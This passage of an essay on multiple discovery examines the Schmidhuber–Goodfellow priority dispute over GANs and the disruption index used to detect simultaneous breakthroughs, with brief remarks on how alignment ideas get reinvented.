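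Some claims that two ideas are the same can also be defended mathematically. Anyone can check that rewind-and-repeat is nearly a quantilizer, so the similarity doesn't depend on a later community declaring it. But the historians are right that matching formulas don't always settle whether two ideas are the same. Todorov and Ziegler used the same KL cost for different reasons, and whether that counts as one idea or two depends on whether the idea includes the reason for using the formula.

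### The dispute over adversarial networks

Machine learning researchers have also argued publicly over whether one idea is the same as another. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which for years were a leading way to generate realistic images. A GAN has two networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator takes both generated and real images and estimates how likely each is to be real. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator rates as real.

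*Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (Schmidhuber, 2019) argues that GANs are an application of a method Schmidhuber published in 1990. In artificial curiosity, one network produces outputs and a second predicts their effects. The second is trained to minimize its prediction error and the first to maximize it, which drives an agent to seek out whatever it can't yet predict. A GAN is the case where the outputs are images and the effect of an image is 1 if it belongs to a given set and 0 if it doesn't.

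Much of this claim checks out. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated image a probability D of being real. The correct answer is 0, so its loss is

$$-\ln(1-D)$$

At D = 0.1 the loss is 0.105, and at D = 0.5 it is 0.693. The discriminator is trained to lower this number and the generator to raise it, as in artificial curiosity.

But the description leaves out the real images. If the second network learned only from the effects of generated images, the effect would almost always be 0, so the network could predict 0 every time and the generator would get no hint of how to improve. GANs work because the discriminator also trains on images that the generator didn't make. Adding them is easy once someone has thought of it, but without them the generator would not learn to produce anything useful.

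Goodfellow's published answer concerns another of Schmidhuber's methods, predictability minimization, from 1991. In this method, an encoder turns data into a code. A predictor is trained to guess each part of the code from the other parts, and the encoder is trained to make those guesses fail. Goodfellow and his coauthors listed three differences in the 2014 paper. First, the competition between networks is the whole training signal in a GAN, while in predictability minimization it assists some other task. Second, the networks compete over different things, since a GAN's generator produces an entire image for the other network to judge. Third, they wrote that predictability minimization was not a minimax game, in which one side minimizes what the other maximizes. Schmidhuber corrects this last point in his paper, but the other two differences remain.

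The field never ruled on the dispute. Schmidhuber interrupted Goodfellow's tutorial at a 2016 conference to press his claim. Goodfellow later wrote that Schmidhuber had reviewed the GAN paper and asked for the method to be renamed "inverse PM", and that the conference organizers had no procedure for judging such complaints. A journal published Schmidhuber's argument in 2020, and in 2024 the conference where GANs first appeared gave the original paper an award for lasting influence.

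Most people credit Goodfellow, whose team showed that the method could generate images. That seems fair for the working technique. Schmidhuber has a good claim to priority for the general idea of a game between two networks, but the resemblance is no evidence that Goodfellow's team got the idea from his 1990 work. Alignment researchers who think others have reinvented a formalism can expect much the same treatment. They may get a paragraph under related work, but no conference committee will decide who is right.

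### Tracing ideas automatically

Some researchers now search for multiple discoveries by computer. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, use the disruption index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on. It is

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

where N_i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, N_j the number that cite both it and its references, and N_k the number that cite only its references. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited papers with scores above 0.2 and looked for groups that had displaced the same earlier work. They also used a language model, Llama 3.1, to help identify multiples.

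Li and colleagues found that a few earlier works had many successors and most had few. If every discovery were equally likely to have rivals, the numbers would be more even. This fits the evidence from protein research that researchers crowd around some problems. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their method can't establish that discoveries were independent. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's. Watson had seen an X-ray image from Franklin's group before building the model, so these were not two separate discoveries.

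The index is also only as reliable as the reference lists it is calculated from. Suppose a paper has a single reference, and ten later papers cite both the paper and that reference. Then N_j is 10, the other counts are zero, and D is −1, the score of a paper that only extends earlier work. Without that reference, the same ten papers would count toward N_i and D would be +1, the score of a complete break with the past. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) criticizes the index for this sensitivity. It also points out that the index can miss both breakthroughs if one of two simultaneous discoverers cites the other, and it proposes a more robust measure to find them.

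Such tools would need different data to help with alignment. Li and colleagues searched about 40 million journal articles and excluded conference papers, where machine learning researchers publish much of their best work. A search like theirs would also miss Christiano's posts on approval and amplification. A useful search would have to include forum posts, workshop papers and code, with reliable dates, and compare their content as well as their citations. Even then, it could only suggest pairs worth investigating. Someone would still have to check the mathematics and ask who had been talking to whom.
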